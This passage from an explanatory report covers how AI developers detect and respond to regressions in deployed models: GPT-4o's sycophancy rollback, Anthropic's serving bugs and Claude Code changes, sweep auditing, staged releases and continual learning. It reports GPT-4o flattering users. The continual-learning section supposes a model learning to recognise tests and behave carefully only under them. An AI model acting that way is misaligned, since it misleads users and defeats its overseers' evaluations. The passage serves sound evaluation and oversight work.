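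OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on those impressions. It released the model and later said this "was the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

A larger user trial would probably not have prevented this, because the trial measured approval, and a flattering model can get more approval. The 400 sycophancy probes in the earlier example cost $40 and would have had a better chance, but only if they covered the relevant kind of sycophancy. For example, testing whether the model stands by a correct sum doesn't show whether it would tell an angry user to quit his job.

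OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only indirect or a matter of judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce small updates, because it had concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". A team writing its own schedule can give testers more weight by requiring someone to write and run a new test before release whenever two experienced testers independently describe the same problem and no existing test measures it.

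### Faults outside the weights

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to report worse answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the models, rather than to a change in the models' weights.

From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a version that could read much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sharply raised this share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

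On 25 August, a bad setting on one type of chip began to make very unlikely tokens probable. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. Around the same time, new code for choosing the next token exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip. The system used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes dropped the best one. A temporary fix from December 2024 had hidden the problem, but engineers removed the fix because they believed they had repaired the cause. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

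Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users described. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still complete a task and pass the test. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and at first nobody connected the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change.

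For serving faults such as the routing fault, stratifying a sweep by type of server works better than enlarging it, as the sample-size formula shows. Suppose correctly routed requests fail 1% of the time and misrouted ones 10%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 1.07%, and detecting that rise takes about 310,000 responses per version. In the worst hour the rate would be 2.4%, and detection would take about 1,300. Testing each type of server separately means comparing 1% with 10%, which takes fewer than 100 responses from each.

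Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and that it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use. It added a check for unexpected characters, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and began building better tools for investigating complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who thought this relied too heavily on evaluations and noted that unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, seemed to be missing. He had a point about the compiler bug, because a program that compared the approximate method with an exact one across many settings might have exposed it without querying Claude.

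### Similar failures since then

Anthropic received another run of complaints in spring 2026. This time the causes were in Claude Code itself, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained that April.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users disliked the change, and the company reversed it on 7 April. Although the change was deliberate, it was a regression for anyone who kept the default, as most people did.

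On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had acted and repeated itself. Human and automated code review, unit tests and staff use all missed the fault, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. A sweep that starts every conversation afresh would miss it too, so a coding assistant's sweep should include sessions resumed after sitting idle.

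Then, on 16 April, Anthropic added a prompt instruction telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no regression. When engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, which is easy to miss without a large test. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

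Anthropic now promises to run a broad test suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, it will also use gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before the rollout continues. More of its staff will use exactly the version that the public gets.

OpenAI investigated whether its coding agent, Codex, had been getting worse. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported in October that the company's engineers had found no single large cause, only gradual shifts in behaviour and several smaller faults. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, a release on 1 October had introduced a fault in a security step that ran before the main program started, and the fault remained after the investigation ended. The developer reported its cause on 8 January 2026,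 and a fix followed.

| Fault | Live from | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude, misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 18 September | 44 |
| Claude, stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, dropped tokens | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Codex, start-up fault | 1 October 2025 | January 2026 | About 100 |
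| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code, word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

All of these ended within the 15 weeks that a quarterly schedule allows, largely because users noticed and complained. Users are much less likely to report that a model has become more willing to help with a pathogen than to complain about forgetfulness or Thai characters, and those who notice may welcome the change.

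### Measuring what the sweep misses

A team can test its sweep by running it on a mix of deliberately damaged and undamaged copies of the model, without telling the people who read the results which are which. The team could fine-tune one copy on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, add Anthropic's word limits to the system prompt of another, and send 1% of a third copy's requests to a badly configured server. The undamaged copies show how often the sweep raises a false alarm.

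If the sweep catches 18 of 20 planted faults, its measured detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. Running the whole sweep on 20 damaged copies would cost $400,000, but when the damage is confined to one known category, the team can rerun only that category for $500 a copy. The team can also measure coverage directly by planting faults of different sizes. It might find, for example, that the sweep detects a ten-point regression in 36 of 40 categories but a one-point regression in only nine.

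An even cheaper version replaces a small share of the saved good answers with known bad ones, then reruns only the graders and the statistics. This tests whether the sweep would detect the bad answers, but not whether its prompts would elicit them from the model.

A team can also test the sweep on faults that really occurred, which aren't limited to those someone thought to plant. It runs the current sweep on old versions in which a full re-evaluation found a regression, and counts how many the sweep flags. For each version, the team has to leave out any probe written in response to that regression, because including it would overstate how well the sweep detects new ones.

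After the lost-reasoning bug, Anthropic similarly reran its automated code reviewer on the code changes that had introduced the fault. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but missed it with Opus 4.6. Anthropic then began giving its reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. One bug is a small sample. A replay should also include harmless changes, because a reviewer that objected to every change would have found the bug too.

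Neither method reveals faults that nobody has ever found. To find those, the team has to run the full set on randomly chosen updates that passed their sweeps. Suppose that in one year the sweeps catch three real regressions among 26 updates and pass the other 23. The team fully tests four of the 23 and finds a regression in one. Each audited update represents 5.75 of those that passed, so the best estimate is that the sweeps missed about six regressions and caught only 34% of the total. Counting the audited regression just once would give 75%, which is too high because it ignores the 19 updates that were not audited.

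Both figures are very uncertain with four audits. Even if all four found no regressions, the team could rule out only a regression rate above 53% among the updates that passed. After three such years the limit would be 22%. The evidence accumulates slowly because each audit costs $500,000, so it makes sense to use the quarterly rounds as audits too, by picking one update at random in each quarter. But two rounds can then fall almost six months apart, which raises the longest time a hidden regression can stay live from about 15 weeks to 26. A company that can't accept this could keep the fixed dates and pay for one extra random audit a year.

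### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an assistant handles a million conversations a day, and the company releases an update to 1% of users for two days, to 10% for three days, and then to everyone. During those first five days, 320,000 conversations use the new version, compared with 5 million if everyone had received it immediately. If the update is bad and the company notices within that time, it has avoided about 94% of the exposure.

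The 1% stage yields 20,000 conversations. If the company grades them all, along with 20,000 conversations from the same days on the old version, it has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad answers from 1% to about 1.3%. If the company checks the results every day, it should use a sequential test.

Live traffic has advantages over any test set because the questions are real, the servers are the ones customers use, and the model gets few cues that it is being tested. Staged release can therefore replace some of the sweep, particularly for style, formatting and faults in the serving system. It still needs graders that measure the right thing. OpenAI's small staged trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o gave a misleading result. Faults can also go unnoticed when a staged release covers only a small share of traffic. Anthropic was already trying out changes on small groups of users in 2025, yet it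 took weeks to untangle faults that affected different users at different times.

A staged release works badly for harm that a rollback can't undo. Suppose one conversation in 100 million gives a capable attacker decisive help with a weapon. At full release this would happen about once every 100 days, but a two-day trial with 1% of users has only a 0.02% chance of including such a conversation. If it does, the monitor detects the problem after the attacker has the answer. A rollback also can't restore a customer's only copy of its records after an agent deletes them, or recall published model weights, since people will keep the copies they downloaded. For these harms the company has to finish the relevant tests before any user gets access.

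### When a model learns during use

The schedule so far assumes that a version stays the same between updates. Under *continual learning*, a model keeps adjusting its weights as it works, for example each time a programmer accepts or rejects its suggestion. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how this can make earlier test results unreliable, even without an attacker. A coding assistant that talks to many security researchers may become better at finding exploitable flaws. If users who argue with a refusal usually turn out to have good reasons, the assistant may learn to give way to anyone who argues. It might also learn to recognise tests and become more careful only during them.

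When Oxford AIGI published the piece in January, frontier models did not yet use continual learning at scale. Memory features, which store facts about a user without changing the weights, pose a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A sweep that uses only blank accounts would miss this, so some test accounts should have a history.

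When a model does learn during use, its number of updates is no longer a useful basis for scheduling sweeps. If the weights changed every hour, a $20,000 sweep of each version would cost about $175 million a year. A weekly sweep of a frozen copy would cost $1.04 million a year, but the live model would keep changing while the team waited for the results.

Oxford AIGI proposes drift bounds, which would limit how far a model can move from the version that evaluators tested and trigger a new evaluation if it exceeded the limit. A team could measure that distance with the disagreement rate on a fixed set of prompts, or with the activation monitor that Nghiem and colleagues tested on fine-tunes. Neither method is ready to be relied on heavily, given the blind spots described earlier. Oxford AIGI also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned and separating the parts that hold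 safety behaviour from the parts that learn, but acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

A simpler arrangement is to let a copy of the model learn in the background and serve users only frozen versions that have passed a sweep. This restores the tiered schedule, but the version users see is a week or two behind the learning copy. The team also has to keep its test conversations out of the learning data. Otherwise the model would train on the tests, and each sweep would be a little less informative than the last.
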